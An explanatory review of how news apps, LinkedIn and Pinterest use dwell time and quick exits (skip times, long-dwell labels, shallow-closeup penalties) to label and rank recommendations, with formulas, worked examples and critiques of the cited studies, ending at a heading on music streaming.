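A click never counts as valid if the reader stays for less than five seconds. Invalid clicks count as negatives, as non-clicks do, so a story that a reader opens and leaves after four seconds gets the same label as one the reader scrolled past. In the researchers' dataset, 89.6 million of 104 million clicks were valid, so about 14% changed from positive to negative.

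Xie and colleagues based the 15-second threshold on the distribution of dwell times, not on readers' opinions. On a logarithmic scale, the times roughly followed a bell curve, and the threshold was set one standard deviation below the mean. About a sixth of a bell curve lies below that point, so about a sixth of clicks would fail the first rule even on a service that satisfied every reader.

The third rule corrects for this but makes the system worse at filtering out clickbait. If nearly everyone who opens a misleading story leaves after six to ten seconds, about 90% of those reads still pass, because the rule compares them only with one another. Only the five-second floor can reject most of an article's clicks from regular users.

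### Why a ten-minute read earns no more than a three-minute one

Xie and colleagues also weighted valid reads by dwell time, but limited the credit for long ones. They assumed that readers gain less and less from each extra minute. They also worried that, if raw time set the weight, long articles and heavy users would dominate training at the expense of short items and light users. For a dwell time of $T$ seconds, the weight is

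$$T_N=\frac{2.319}{1+e^{-(T-15)/20}}-0.744$$

The curve is steepest at 15 seconds, the first rule's cutoff, and is almost flat by 200 seconds, one standard deviation above the mean.

| Dwell time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.13 |
| 15 seconds | 0.42 |
| 30 seconds | 0.83 |
| 60 seconds | 1.35 |
| 200 seconds | 1.57 |
| 600 seconds | 1.57 |

The model makes two predictions, one trained with these weights and one without, and ranks articles by their sum. The published formula for the weighted part also applies the weights to negatives, so a non-click, with a dwell time of zero, would have zero weight, and an invalid click of 14 seconds would count more than twice as heavily against an article as one of six seconds. This may be a notation error, since it contradicts the purpose of the method.

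In a seven-day A/B test on nearly five million users, using valid reads as the positive labels raised the click rate by 1.9%. Adding the weights brought the gain to 2.6%. Clicks and impressions per user also rose, while dwell time fell. The shortest reads became longer and the longest became shorter. A model trained only on clicks predicted clicks best in offline tests but produced fewer clicks when used for live recommendations.

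Xie and colleagues see the fall in dwell time as an acceptable trade-off for more efficient reading. The figures would look much the same if the new system favoured shorter articles, because readers would then have time to open more of them. A week of click data cannot separate the two explanations, and the researchers did not ask readers which feed they preferred.

### Short reads that satisfied the reader

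In April 2020, a news app might have carried the headline "City schools to stay closed until 6 May". A parent could have tapped it to check the date, found it confirmed in the first line, and left after four seconds. The parent would still have wanted to see the next such notice, but WeChat's rules would label the click as negative, even if most other readers left just as quickly.

In *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest in a News Application*, Homma, Seki and colleagues (2020) asked whether brief reads show a lack of interest. They studied about 12,000 regular users of Gunosy, a Japanese news app, who made about 3.25 million clicks on 95,000 articles over two weeks in April 2020. The most common dwell times were around 0.2 and 2 seconds. The researchers defined short dwell times as five seconds or less, which covered 28% of clicks.

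The researchers converted each headline into 300 numbers based on its words, then averaged the numbers for the headlines each user had opened to profile that user's interests. The profiles fell into four groups, and typical dwell time differed widely between them.

| Main interest of the group | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| Idol groups and bikini models | 8.1 seconds |
| Cooking and lifestyle | 12.9 seconds |
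| Entertainment | 22.2 seconds |
| Politics, domestic news and COVID-19 | 26.7 seconds |

Article length did not explain the pattern, since it barely correlated with dwell time and the cooking articles were long. Homma and colleagues suggest that many readers in the first group came for the pictures and left satisfied once they had seen them. For a typical reader in that group, a ten-second threshold would count more than half of clicks as rejections.

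The researchers then built two profiles for each user, one from short reads and one from longer reads. For 30.87% of users, the two profiles fell into different groups. In the largest shift, 851 users whose longer reads placed them in the cooking and lifestyle group moved to the idols and models group when only their short reads counted. Homma and colleagues conclude that short reads reflect interests that a system would miss if it discarded those reads.

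That conclusion goes further than the evidence. People who kept falling for misleading headlines on subjects they didn't care about would also have short reads that differed from their long ones. Some users would have changed groups even if the researchers had split their clicks at random, and the study does not report how many. It treats continued use of the app as a sign of satisfaction, but it only included people who had used the app on at least five days, so anyone who had left in annoyance was missing.

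The other 69% of users closed articles within five seconds that were broadly about the same subjects as the ones they kept open longer. A system that treated each quick exit as dislike of the subject would have steered these users away from their main interests. They may still have disliked the particular articles they closed.

### From training label to warning light

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural News Recommendation with Negative Feedback*, kept short reads as positive training labels but changed how they enter the user's history. Their model, tested on MSN News, builds one profile from articles the user read for at least ten seconds and another from articles the user left sooner. It compares each candidate article with both and adds the results:

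$$\hat{y}=w_p\,\hat{y}_p+w_n\,\hat{y}_n$$

Here $\hat{y}_p$ measures the candidate's similarity to the longer reads and $\hat{y}_n$ its similarity to the short ones. The model learns both weights from data. If people tend to click again on the kind of story they left quickly, $w_n$ can be positive, and similarity to the short reads then raises the candidate's score.

With the second profile added, the model ranked a clicked article above an unclicked one 69.0% of the time, up from 68.2%. This shows that short reads help to predict clicks, but the test counted every click as a success, however short the read. In *FeedRec* (2021), Wu, Wu and other colleagues classed closing an article quickly as strong feedback, along with finishing it, and a plain click or skip as weak.

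A more recent study used quick exits only to check a recommender's results. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) tested personalised ranking on about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten over 34 days. It counted a click as "canceled" if the reader stayed for five seconds or less or scrolled through less than 10% of the article. With personalisation, the click rate rose by 14.6%, while the share of canceled clicks stayed at 1.5%. That share should have risen if the system had been promoting clickbait. The average time spent on an article rose slightly, from 103 to 105 seconds.

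Mistakes do less harm when the threshold is used in a test rather than in training. If some canceled clicks came from satisfied readers, they would have appeared in both halves of the test and largely offset each other, whereas in training each one would have counted against an article.

Aftenposten's 1.5% is far below Gunosy's 28%, although both studies used a five-second cutoff and Aftenposten's definition also included people who barely scrolled. Paying subscribers to one newspaper probably choose articles more carefully than users of a free app that gathers stories from many publishers. Data cleaning may also have lowered Aftenposten's figure, since Holzleitner and colleagues removed users with many very short visits, assuming they were bots. Some of those users may have been people with reading habits like those of Gunosy's users.

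Some news apps still cannot apply any of these rules. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited six months of logs from a mobile news app, up to the end of June 2026. The logs recorded 17,512 clicks but not how long people spent on each article, so Park counted each click as an article opened and made no claim about how much of it the person had read.

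## LinkedIn: when a scroll-past counts as a skip

News apps time a reader from the click onwards, but LinkedIn members do much of their reading in the feed and can finish a post without tapping anything. Until 2020, LinkedIn ranked the feed by predicted clicks and "viral actions", meaning reactions, comments and shares. Search Engine Journal's *LinkedIn Now Factors ‘Dwell Time’ Into its Algorithm* reports two problems the company saw with this. Passive members rarely take any of these actions, and an action either happens or doesn't, so it doesn't measure how long someone spent with a post.

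*Optimizing Machine Learned Models Based on Dwell Time of Networked-Transmitted Content Items* (2020), a LinkedIn patent application, gives the example of two members who each scroll past a post without acting on it, one after 0.8 seconds and the other after 12 seconds. A model trained on actions labels both impressions 0. LinkedIn wanted to distinguish them by deciding how quick a scroll-past must be to count as a skip.

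### Starting the clock

In a May 2020 engineering post quoted by Social Media Today, Siddharth Dangi and colleagues at LinkedIn wrote that dwell time on the feed "starts measuring when at least half of a feed update is visible". LinkedIn separately measures the time a member spends on the content after a click. According to the patent application, the member's app sends a time-stamped message when a post comes into view and another when it leaves, and LinkedIn calculates the time between them. LinkedIn assumes that members look at whatever is visible, although the application says they might not.

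If the clock under the half-visible rule also stops at the halfway mark, it runs for as long as the middle of the post is on the screen. Someone who scrolls steadily at one screen height per second therefore gives every post one second, regardless of its height. (The exception is a post more than two screens tall, which would never start the clock because half of it can't be visible at once.) The patent application also allows for a clock that runs while a single pixel is showing. At the same scrolling speed, a full-screen post would then collect two seconds and a post a fifth as tall would collect 1.2. The half-visible rule removes this advantage, so tall posts can collect more time only if people slow down to read them.

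### Reading the skip time off a curve

To find the threshold, LinkedIn starts with a large set of past impressions, each with its dwell time and a record of whether the member clicked or took a viral action. It then estimates how often impressions of about $T$ seconds led to an action:

$$P(\text{action}\mid d\approx T)=\frac{[F(T+\varepsilon)-F(T-\varepsilon)]\;P(\text{action})}{P(T-\varepsilon\le d\le T+\varepsilon)}$$

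Here $d$ is the dwell time, $\varepsilon$ is a small margin, and $F(t)$ is the share of impressions lasting less than $t$ seconds among those with an action. This is Bayes' rule again, and all the quantities on the right come from counting. The table shows the results for invented figures in which 5% of all impressions have an action.

| Dwell time | Share of all impressions | Share of impressions with an action | Chance of an action |
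|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 second | 8% | 0.4% | 0.25% |
| About 2 seconds | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| About 5 seconds | 1.5% | 1.8% | 6% |

As $T$ increases, the chance of an action stays close to zero at first and then climbs. The skip time is a point where the chance is still very small. The application gives 0.01 as an example of "very small" but then refers to the same cut-off as 0.02. With the invented figures, 0.01 gives a skip time of two seconds. Engineers can also train a ranking model with each of several skip times and keep the skip time that performs best.

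LinkedIn then labels each impression shorter than the skip time as a skip and the rest as non-skips, and trains a model to predict the label. The patent application allows separate skip times for different post types, devices, countries or members, but in 2020 the company used a single skip time. According to RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts*, Dangi and colleagues called it "a good choice of threshold for all of the heterogenous types" of post, and LinkedIn has never published the value. The patent application uses two seconds as an example.

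The curve is weaker evidence of rejection than it looks. Reading a post, deciding to respond and finding the button all take time, and the post stays on screen while someone types a comment. Almost nobody could act on a post within one second, however much they liked it. LinkedIn therefore identifies views too short for an action, and assumes they are also too short to be of any value. This is hard to reconcile with the application's argument for using dwell time, that members find value in posts they don't click. If a member sees that a former colleague has a new job, is pleased and scrolls on after a second and a half, LinkedIn records a skip.

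### The 2020 penalty

LinkedIn put the new prediction straight into the ranking score. RecurPost quotes Dangi and colleagues as saying that they reduced every post's score "by an amount proportional to the predicted P(skip) value":

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}-\lambda\,P(\text{skip})$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1. A post with an old score of 0.30 and a 70% chance of being skipped drops to 0.23. Another post with an old score of 0.27 and a 30% chance of being skipped drops to 0.24, so it now ranks above the first. Because the penalty depends on a prediction, a post can move down a member's feed before that member has seen it. The patent application suggests that past skip rates for an author's posts, or for a type of post, would be among the most useful inputs to the prediction. An author whose earlier posts people scrolled past would then get a larger penalty on the next one.

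RecurPost describes the mechanism as a penalty for being skipped rather than a bonus for being read. As with X's scroll-past penalty, a bonus of the same size for staying past the skip time would rank posts in the same order. But RecurPost is right that the 2020 rule did not reward posts for holding a reader longer, because every view past the skip time got the same label, whether it lasted three seconds or three minutes.

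Social Media Today guessed that the change would hurt "broetry", posts that put a blank line after every sentence so that people have to click "See more" to find out what they are about. Ranking by clicks rewards these posts. A skip penalty does little to stop them, since a teaser that makes people hesitate for three seconds doesn't count as a skip. Discounting "click bounces", LinkedIn's name for clicks that people abandon within seconds, would have more effect. The patent application proposes relabelling bounces as non-clicks, much as WeChat does with its shortest reads.

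### From skips to long dwell

A skip threshold can show whether someone looked at an item or only glanced at it, but not whether they read it carefully. *LiRank* (Borisyuk, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a "long dwell" label that LinkedIn introduced to detect members who read with interest but take no action. Dwell times were too erratic for a model to predict directly, whether in seconds or on a logarithmic scale. A fixed threshold would have favoured content that people naturally spend longer on and gone out of date as habits changed.

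LinkedIn therefore counts an impression as a long dwell if it lasted longer than a chosen percentile, such as the 90th, of viewing times for impressions with a similar position in the feed, content type and platform. It measures the distributions of these viewing times again every day. If the 90th percentile were 20 seconds for text posts and 45 seconds for videos, 30 seconds would be a long dwell on a text post but not on a video.

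Because the cut-off is the 90th percentile, about a tenth of impressions in every group get the label, regardless of the quality of the posts. Yahoo's adjustment for device and format had the same drawback. The other nine-tenths get a 0, including both posts that people enjoyed and read to the end and posts they scrolled straight past.

According to Borisyuk and colleagues, the long-dwell model raised total time spent by 0.8%, time per post by 1% and the number of visits by 0.2%. The model was trained on a goal closely related to time spent, so the increase in visits is better evidence that members liked the result. People can spend longer on a feed without wanting to come back to it.

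LinkedIn still predicts skips, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026), which reports that the ranking model LinkedIn described in March predicts clicks, skips and long dwells as "passive" tasks, alongside likes, comments and shares. Tim Jurka, a vice-president of engineering at LinkedIn, told Software Engineering Daily (2026) in August that the feed still uses negative predictions, such as whether a member will pass over a post after it has been on screen for a second. RecurPost notes that LinkedIn has not said whether the 2020 subtraction still applies, but Jurka's account makes it likely that predicted skips still lower a post's score in some form. Jurka also said that LinkedIn personalises the weights of actions for each member, so the same predicted skip might lower a post's score more in one person's feed than in another's.

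The skip doesn't appear at every stage, however. *Connected Content Retriever* (September 2026) describes a model that narrows the pool of posts before the main ranking model ranks them. This simpler model scores posts on three predictions: a click, a long dwell, and a "contribution" (a like, comment or share).

### Keeping one non-click in ten

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes what is now the main ranking model. It takes as input up to 1,000 of a member's past impressions in order, each followed by a record of what the member did, and predicts the member's response to new posts. In A/B tests, it raised time spent by 2.10% and contributions by 3.52% compared with the previous model.

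Most impressions end without a click, and storing and training on all of them takes a lot of storage and computation. LinkedIn therefore keeps each unclicked impression with a probability of 0.1. This also lets the history reach further back. At a click rate of 5%, a history of 1,000 impressions would span nearly 6,900 original impressions.

The thinning distorts the click rate. Of 1,000 impressions with a true click rate of 5%, the sample keeps all 50 with a click and about 95 of the 950 without. The click rate in the sample is 50/145, or about 34%. In general, if LinkedIn keeps non-clicks with probability $s$, a true rate $p$ appears as $q$, and the second formula recovers it:

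$$q=\frac{p}{p+s(1-p)},\qquad p=\frac{s\,q}{s\,q+1-q}$$

The correction doesn't affect a ranking based on clicks alone, because a higher $p$ always gives a higher $q$, but it matters when the score adds several predictions together. For example, a post with a true click rate of 10% is twice as likely to get a click as one with a rate of 5%, but in the sample their rates are about 53% and 34%, a ratio of about 1.5. Advertising also needs true probabilities, because LinkedIn's ad prices depend on predicted click rates, as Borisyuk and colleagues point out.

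The same formula doesn't work for long dwells, because LinkedIn samples the data by click, keeping every click but only about a tenth of the non-clicks. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 impressions are long dwells, 30 with a click and 70 without. The sample keeps the 30 and about seven of the 70, which makes 37 out of 145, or 26%. The formula converts that 26% to about 3%, but the true rate is 10%. Counting each sampled non-click ten times corrects this by restoring the right total for every label.

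Hertel and colleagues train on the thinned data but test on the full data, because they found that thinned test data made the model look better than it was. The invented example suggests why. A model that could tell only which posts a member will click, given one impression with a long dwell and one without, would pick out the long dwell 64% of the time on the full data (counting ties as half right) and 81% of the time on the thinned data. Thinning removes most of the long dwells that came without a click, which this model can't identify.

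### Hurried and leisurely sessions

Hertel and colleagues also found that dwell labels within one visit to the feed are correlated. If a member spends more than 15 seconds on the first post, later posts in that session are more likely than posts from other sessions to be viewed for more than 15 seconds.

This caused a problem in training because the histories often contained several posts from one session, so the model could use the member's response to one post to predict the response to the next. When LinkedIn ranks a fresh batch of posts, the member hasn't responded to any of them yet, so a model that relies on these clues performs worse than it did in training. The researchers tried hiding posts from the same session, and also tried shuffling the order within each session. Hiding them is more principled because shuffling leaves some of the clues, but both methods stopped the overfitting.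 The researchers chose shuffling because it made training faster.

The correlation also affects how strongly a skip suggests that a post was unwanted. Someone checking the feed between meetings will scroll past good posts as well as bad ones. Suppose a member skips 70% of the posts they would have wanted and 90% of the others in a hurried session, but 10% and 50% in a leisurely one. A skip then multiplies the odds that the post was unwanted by about 1.3 in the hurried session and by 5 in the leisurely one, yet a threshold that ignores the session gives both skips the same label.

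### Ignored posts as history and as counterexamples

Before ranking posts, LinkedIn has to find suitable ones from outside a member's network. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks 2,000 candidates from several million posts. It uses a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, to turn text about the member, including their profile and posts from their history, into a list of numbers. It does the same with the text of each post, then picks the posts whose numbers are most similar to the member's.

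The researchers tested whether that history should include posts the member had seen but ignored. They measured the share of the final ranking model's highest-rated suggested posts that also appeared in the retrieval model's top ten. This share was 0.398 with all posts in the history, and rose to 0.424 when they replaced the ignored posts with more posts the member had engaged with.

However, ignored posts were useful as negatives in training. The basic method trains the model to distinguish a post the member engaged with from posts in other members' training examples. Adding one post that the member had seen and ignored improved the same measure by 2.0%, and adding two improved it by 3.6%.

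These results are compatible because the ignored posts are used in different ways. In the history, they help describe what the member likes. The model averages over all the words in that description, so a post about cryptocurrency that the member scrolled past may pull the average towards cryptocurrency unless the model learns to give it less weight. The history also has a maximum length, so every ignored post displaces one that the member did engage with. The test removed ignored posts and made room for engaged ones at the same time, so it doesn't show whether ignored posts do harm or are merely less informative than their replacements. PPC Land reports that filtering them out cut memory use per training example by 37% and made training 2.6 times faster, which would have been a reason to drop them even if accuracy had stayed the same.

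An ignored post used as a negative is labeled as a wrong answer, and it is a difficult one. The model can easily rule out a post about nursing for an electrical engineer, but it has to learn finer distinctions to rule out a post about power grids that the engineer saw and passed over. Training pushes each negative away from the member in proportion to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the negative's similarity to the member and $\tau$ is a constant. If $\tau$ is 0.1, an ignored post with a similarity of 0.5 is pushed about 55 times as hard as a random post with a similarity of 0.1.

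That also makes false negatives harmful, as with BPR, because the member may have ignored the post about power grids only for lack of time. But training uses five million pairs of members and posts, so such errors can partly average out, whereas a misleading entry in the history directly changes what one member sees. The reported gains show that the retrieval model's results match those of the final ranking model more closely, but the ranking model learned from the same kinds of behaviour, so the gains don't show how many false negatives there are.

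The ranking model, by contrast, keeps some ignored posts in its history. Each post takes up only two entries, one for the post and one for the member's actions, so an ignored post uses little space and the history clearly records that the member took no action on it.

### Long posts and fast readers

A skip time of about two seconds gives long posts little advantage, since a short post can also hold someone for two seconds. The long-dwell label favours long posts much more, because few people can spend 20 seconds on two lines. LinkedIn compares text posts with other text posts, but a 300-word essay and a two-line announcement may still face the same threshold. In 2020, Social Media Today concluded that people should grab readers' attention and keep it for as long as possible.

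Time on screen also rises when a chart is confusing, a claim is infuriating, or the reader puts the phone down. Jurka told Software Engineering Daily that LinkedIn's product managers separately write policies defining good content, and that people and AI tools check the feed against them. These checks can catch posts that hold attention for bad reasons, but the standard is LinkedIn's idea of good content, not the member's.

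The long-dwell label is most plainly inaccurate for fast readers. With a threshold of 20 seconds, someone who reads four words a second produces a long dwell on any text post of more than 80 words that they read to the end. Someone who reads eight words a second needs a post of more than 160 words. Both may enjoy a 120-word post equally, but only the slower reader's visit gets the label. The fast reader's few long dwells therefore come almost entirely from very long posts, so the model learns to show them more of those. Their lower overall rate of long dwells does no harm in itself, because the feed only has to rank posts for one person at a time. LinkedIn already sets the threshold by position, content type and platform. Adding reading speed would reduce the error, but LinkedIn would first have to distinguish fast readers from people who are often bored.

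## Pinterest: a penalty for quickly abandoned pins

Pinterest is a service for finding and saving images, which it calls pins. Its main page, the Homefeed, is a grid of recommended pins. Tapping a pin opens a larger view of it, which Pinterest calls a closeup. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes this page as showing the pin with its title, its description and a save button, above a grid of related pins. Tapping a related pin opens another closeup with its own related pins, so people can keep moving from pin to pin.

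Some closeups last less than a second. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* how Pinterest turned these quick exits into a penalty. Pinterest started with a single threshold for all users, like LinkedIn's skip time in 2020, but it had bad effects on less active users, and the company replaced it with two thresholds.

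### The rule and the penalty

A closeup is "shallow" if the user leaves it within a threshold time and takes no "high-intent" action in the chain of pins that follows. High-intent actions include saving a pin, exploring further through related pins, and making a long click, which Jiang and colleagues define as a visit of more than 35 seconds to the website behind a pin. For step $i$ of user $u$'s visit, the indicator is

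$$\mathbb{I}^{SC}_{u,i}=\mathbb{I}\big[A_{u,i}=\text{closeup}\;\wedge\;d_{u,i}<\delta_{\text{state}(u)}\;\wedge\;I^{pos}_{u,i}=0\big]$$

It equals 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. $A$ is the user's action, $d$ is the dwell time, and $\delta_{\text{state}(u)}$ is the threshold for the user's group. $I^{pos}$ is 1 if a high-intent action follows.

Suppose the threshold is one second and someone opens a photograph of a bookcase. If they go back to the Homefeed after 0.7 seconds and do nothing more, the closeup is shallow. If they instead tap a related pin after 0.7 seconds and save that one, the first closeup isn't shallow, because it led to a save.

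The penalty for a visit is the number of shallow closeups multiplied by a constant $\lambda$:

$$R^{neg}=-\lambda\sum_i\mathbb{I}^{SC}_{u,i}$$

On the Homefeed, Pinterest applies this penalty through its ranking model. *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the model, which estimates the chance that a user will save, click or hide each candidate pin and ranks the pins by a weighted sum of these estimates. The 2026 version adds the chance of a shallow closeup, with a negative weight. A pin can therefore rank lower for a user who has never seen it, as with LinkedIn's predicted skips.

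If an ordinary closeup has a weight of $w$, the two closeup terms together are

$$w\,P(\text{closeup})-\lambda\,P(\text{shallow})=w\,P(\text{full})+(w-\lambda)\,P(\text{shallow})$$

where a full closeup is any that isn't shallow. The penalty therefore gives the two kinds of closeup different weights. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $w$, a likely shallow closeup still helps a pin, only less than a full one. If the two are equal, it adds nothing, as if the user had never tapped, which is how WeChat labels its shortest reads. A pin loses by attracting shallow closeups only if $\lambda$ is larger than $w$.

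As an invented example, suppose $w$ is 1. Pin A has a 12% chance of a closeup and a 6% chance of a shallow one, while Pin B has a 9% chance of a closeup and a 1% chance of a shallow one. Without a penalty, A scores 0.12 and B 0.09. With $\lambda$ at 1, A scores 0.06 and B 0.08. B overtakes A once $\lambda$ passes 0.6. The paper doesn't give Pinterest's value for $\lambda$. An automated search sets the weights, and the company aims to improve measures related to return visits while keeping immediate engagement steady.

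This term penalizes only pins that people tap and then quickly leave, so it doesn't affect a pin that nobody opens. Pinterest uses inaction as a negative signal elsewhere. In *TransAct V2*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict users' next actions and found that pins a user had seen but not engaged with made better negative examples than pins taken from other users' histories.

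### Choosing a threshold

Like LinkedIn, Pinterest plotted the chance of an action against viewing time, but it counted the actions people took after viewing the pin. Someone who leaves a pin after half a second can still save another one later, so a lack of time to act explains less of Pinterest's curve than of LinkedIn's.

Closeups shorter than one second were much less likely than longer ones to lead to a high-intent action, and users were more likely to end their visit right after them. These short closeups were also about as common as saves, so a model would have plenty of examples to learn from.

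Pinterest then compared seven candidate rules. Wang and colleagues say these came from three thresholds (0.5, 1 and 2 seconds), each with and without the condition that no valuable action follows, but that gives only six rules. Very short thresholds produced too few labels to have a reliable effect. Long ones added too much noise and made the label worse at predicting whether people would return.

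Pinterest uses return visits to choose all its new signals, positive and negative. The researchers took people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, recorded what they did on one day, and checked whether they used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% did. A model trained on the day's behaviour could tell someone who made this change from someone who didn't 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful but weak, since even at 70%, only about 11% of the tenth of people it scored highest would make the change, assuming the scores for both groups followed bell curves of equal width.

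Raw counts of activity were misleading because someone who sees more pins also taps more. The researchers divided each count by the number of pins shown and compared the result with the same person's usual rate. After this adjustment, light contact with many topics and clicks on pins changed from good signs to bad ones, while saves and long chains of related pins remained good signs. In a separate analysis, people who had just opened and saved a pin on the Homefeed viewed an average of another 7.8 pages of pins before leaving, compared with 4.45 for people who had only arrived there. The median time before returning was about 2.2 hours shorter for people whose visits lasted more than five minutes than for people with shorter visits.

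Changing a labeling rule used to require rebuilding the training data, which took about three weeks per idea. Pinterest now stores each user's actions for the day in order and works out the labels during training. This cut the time from idea to experiment to about two days and makes it easy to compare several thresholds.

### The one-second rule fails

The first launch used a one-second threshold for everyone, and overall Homefeed results improved. But Pinterest kept measuring and found that engagement and retention were falling among "non-core" users, whom Xia and colleagues defined in 2023 as people who had not saved a pin to a board in the past 28 days. Wang and colleagues don't report the size of the fall.

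An average can hide such a problem. Suppose core users are 30% of the people on a service and account for 85% of its sessions. If their sessions rise by 0.3% while sessions among the other 70% of people fall by 0.5%, total sessions still rise by 0.18%. Short tests make this worse, because someone who opens the app once a month may not appear in a two-week test. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed mathematically that heavy users can contribute a large part of the gap between a test's result and what happens after launch.

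Pinterest also found that under the one-second rule, more people went from the Homefeed into chains of related pins, but engagement that began elsewhere on the service fell. Some of the Homefeed's gain had therefore replaced engagement that would have begun on other pages.

When the researchers plotted the two groups separately, the chance of a later action rose sharply once a closeup lasted about one second for core users and about half a second for non-core users. A closeup of 0.7 seconds was therefore a poor sign for core users and a fairly ordinary one for non-core users.

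The no-later-action condition doesn't remove this difference. Suppose 0.7-second closeups lead to an action 5% of the time for core users and 20% of the time for non-core users, and people who are interested in a pin act half the time. Interested people then make up 10% of core users' closeups and 40% of non-core users'. The rule exempts everyone who acts. Out of every 100 closeups in each group, the false negatives are therefore 5 of the remaining 95 for core users, or about 5%, and 20 of the remaining 80 for non-core users, or 25%.

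The condition may also protect non-core users less than it seems to. Saving a pin is one of the main ways to show that a closeup was worthwhile, and non-core users are by definition people who haven't been saving. If someone browses Pinterest every evening for ideas but never saves anything, only some other action, such as a long click, can keep a quick closeup from being penalized.

The paper doesn't explain why the curve rises earlier for non-core users. The opposite might seem more likely, since experienced users should find what they want faster. Perhaps frequent users open many pins out of habit and close most of them, so a short closeup means less to them.

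### Separate thresholds

For the second launch, Pinterest kept the one-second threshold for core users and lowered it to half a second for everyone else. It then ran the automated search again to set the penalty's weight. A month-long A/B test gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Successful sessions | +0.16% |
| Unsuccessful sessions | −0.40% |
| Total time spent | +0.35% |
| Time spent on the Homefeed | +0.2% |
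| Time spent on related pins | +0.5% |

Long sessions became more common, and people hid and reported fewer pins. Time spent rose by 0.46% for core users and 0.24% for the others, while successful sessions rose by 0.16% in both groups. The numbers of daily and weekly users also trended upwards in both groups, unlike in the first launch.

These effects are small for any one person, since 0.16% is one extra successful session in 625. Wang and colleagues conclude that separate thresholds work better than a single one. That is plausible, but the second launch also used a newly tuned weight. A weaker penalty might have stopped the harm to non-core users even with the old threshold. The paper reports no test that changed only the threshold.

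A session counts as "successful" if the user does at least one thing from a list that includes saving, searching, downloading and opening a closeup, so a visit with a single closeup of 0.3 seconds would count. This makes the increase slightly more impressive, because a penalty on shallow closeups should remove some of these successes.

However, successful sessions can increase either because people visit more often or because more of their existing visits include an action. Successful sessions rose by 0.16% and unsuccessful ones fell by 0.40%, so the total number of sessions rose only if there had been fewer than two unsuccessful sessions for every five successful ones. The paper doesn't give that ratio, so the trends in daily and weekly users are better evidence that people came back more often.

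Pinterest later added a separate penalty to the model that ranks related pins. People spend longer on closeups of these pins, and the curve suggested a threshold of two seconds. This version counts every closeup under two seconds as shallow, whatever the user does next. In another month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.14% and sessions longer than five minutes by 0.70%.

| Where the rule applies | Threshold | Does a later action exempt the closeup? |
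|---|---|---|
| Homefeed, core users | 1 second | Yes |
| Homefeed, non-core users | 0.5 seconds | Yes |
| Related pins | 2 seconds | No |

The same behaviour can therefore get different labels. A closeup of 1.5 seconds always counts as shallow among related pins but never on the Homefeed. If someone opens a related pin, saves it at once and moves on within two seconds, this produces a positive label for predicting saves and a negative one for the new penalty.

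### Rejection defined by return visits

Pinterest chose its rule because shallow closeups predict that people will do less on the service and return to it less, but this doesn't show that people disliked the pins. Suppose someone who is cooking opens a pin they remember, reads the oven temperature off the picture and closes the app within a second. The pin gave them what they needed, but Pinterest's rule counts this as a shallow closeup, and the end of the visit is one of the outcomes that made such closeups look bad. An accidental tap gets the same label, although it shows nothing about the pin.

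It is still reasonable to think that return visits reflect what users want, because people have to decide to open an app again, whereas they can stare at something without meaning to. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) define retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform" in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop with staff from several platforms. Participants generally believed that ranking by many kinds of quality measure improved long-term retention. If low-quality pins drive people away, a company can find some of those pins by looking for signs that users are leaving.

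The fall in hides and reports supports this view, because these are explicit negative feedback and Pinterest didn't use them to define a shallow closeup. Xia and colleagues took a high rate of hiding to mean that the system was recommending pins people did not find relevant. But few people use such buttons. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than "follow", so the fall may be weak evidence about everyone else.

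*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier research showing that people may also return to a service out of habit, compulsion or lack of an alternative. A rule chosen because it predicts return visits cannot distinguish these motives from satisfaction.

Another weakness of the screening is that its results are, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, "observational rather than causal". Someone planning a wedding will save many pins, follow long chains of related ones and come back the next day, almost whatever Pinterest shows them. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that people who soon revisit a saved pin are more active over the following month, but warn that active people may simply come back sooner. The first launch shows how much this matters. The rule the screening selected went wrong for non-core users, even though Pinterest had built the screening around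 people who rarely used the service, a group that probably overlaps heavily with non-core users.

The A/B tests are much stronger evidence. They show that the second version of the penalty changed what people did within about a month. That is longer than the one or two weeks that Cunningham and colleagues call typical for a launch test, but it may still be too short to show long-term effects. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. At YouTube, demoting "trashy" videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but watch time recovered within three months and then rose.

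How often people visit also changes slowly. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed two million infrequent users of a large Google platform and found that only 2.3% had become frequent users after five months. Over a longer observation period, those who became frequent users took a median of 14 weeks, so a month-long test would miss most such changes.

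Wang and colleagues report no survey asking users whether the pins they had abandoned were unwelcome or whether they preferred the new feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that claims about long-term value need evidence of desires people have expressed, and suggests surveys of regret as a check. Such questions might help most with the group that Pinterest's first rule misjudged. In *Retentive Relevance*, answers to a survey question predicted next-day return better than engagement did, especially for people with little past activity.

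## Music streaming: what a skipped song says

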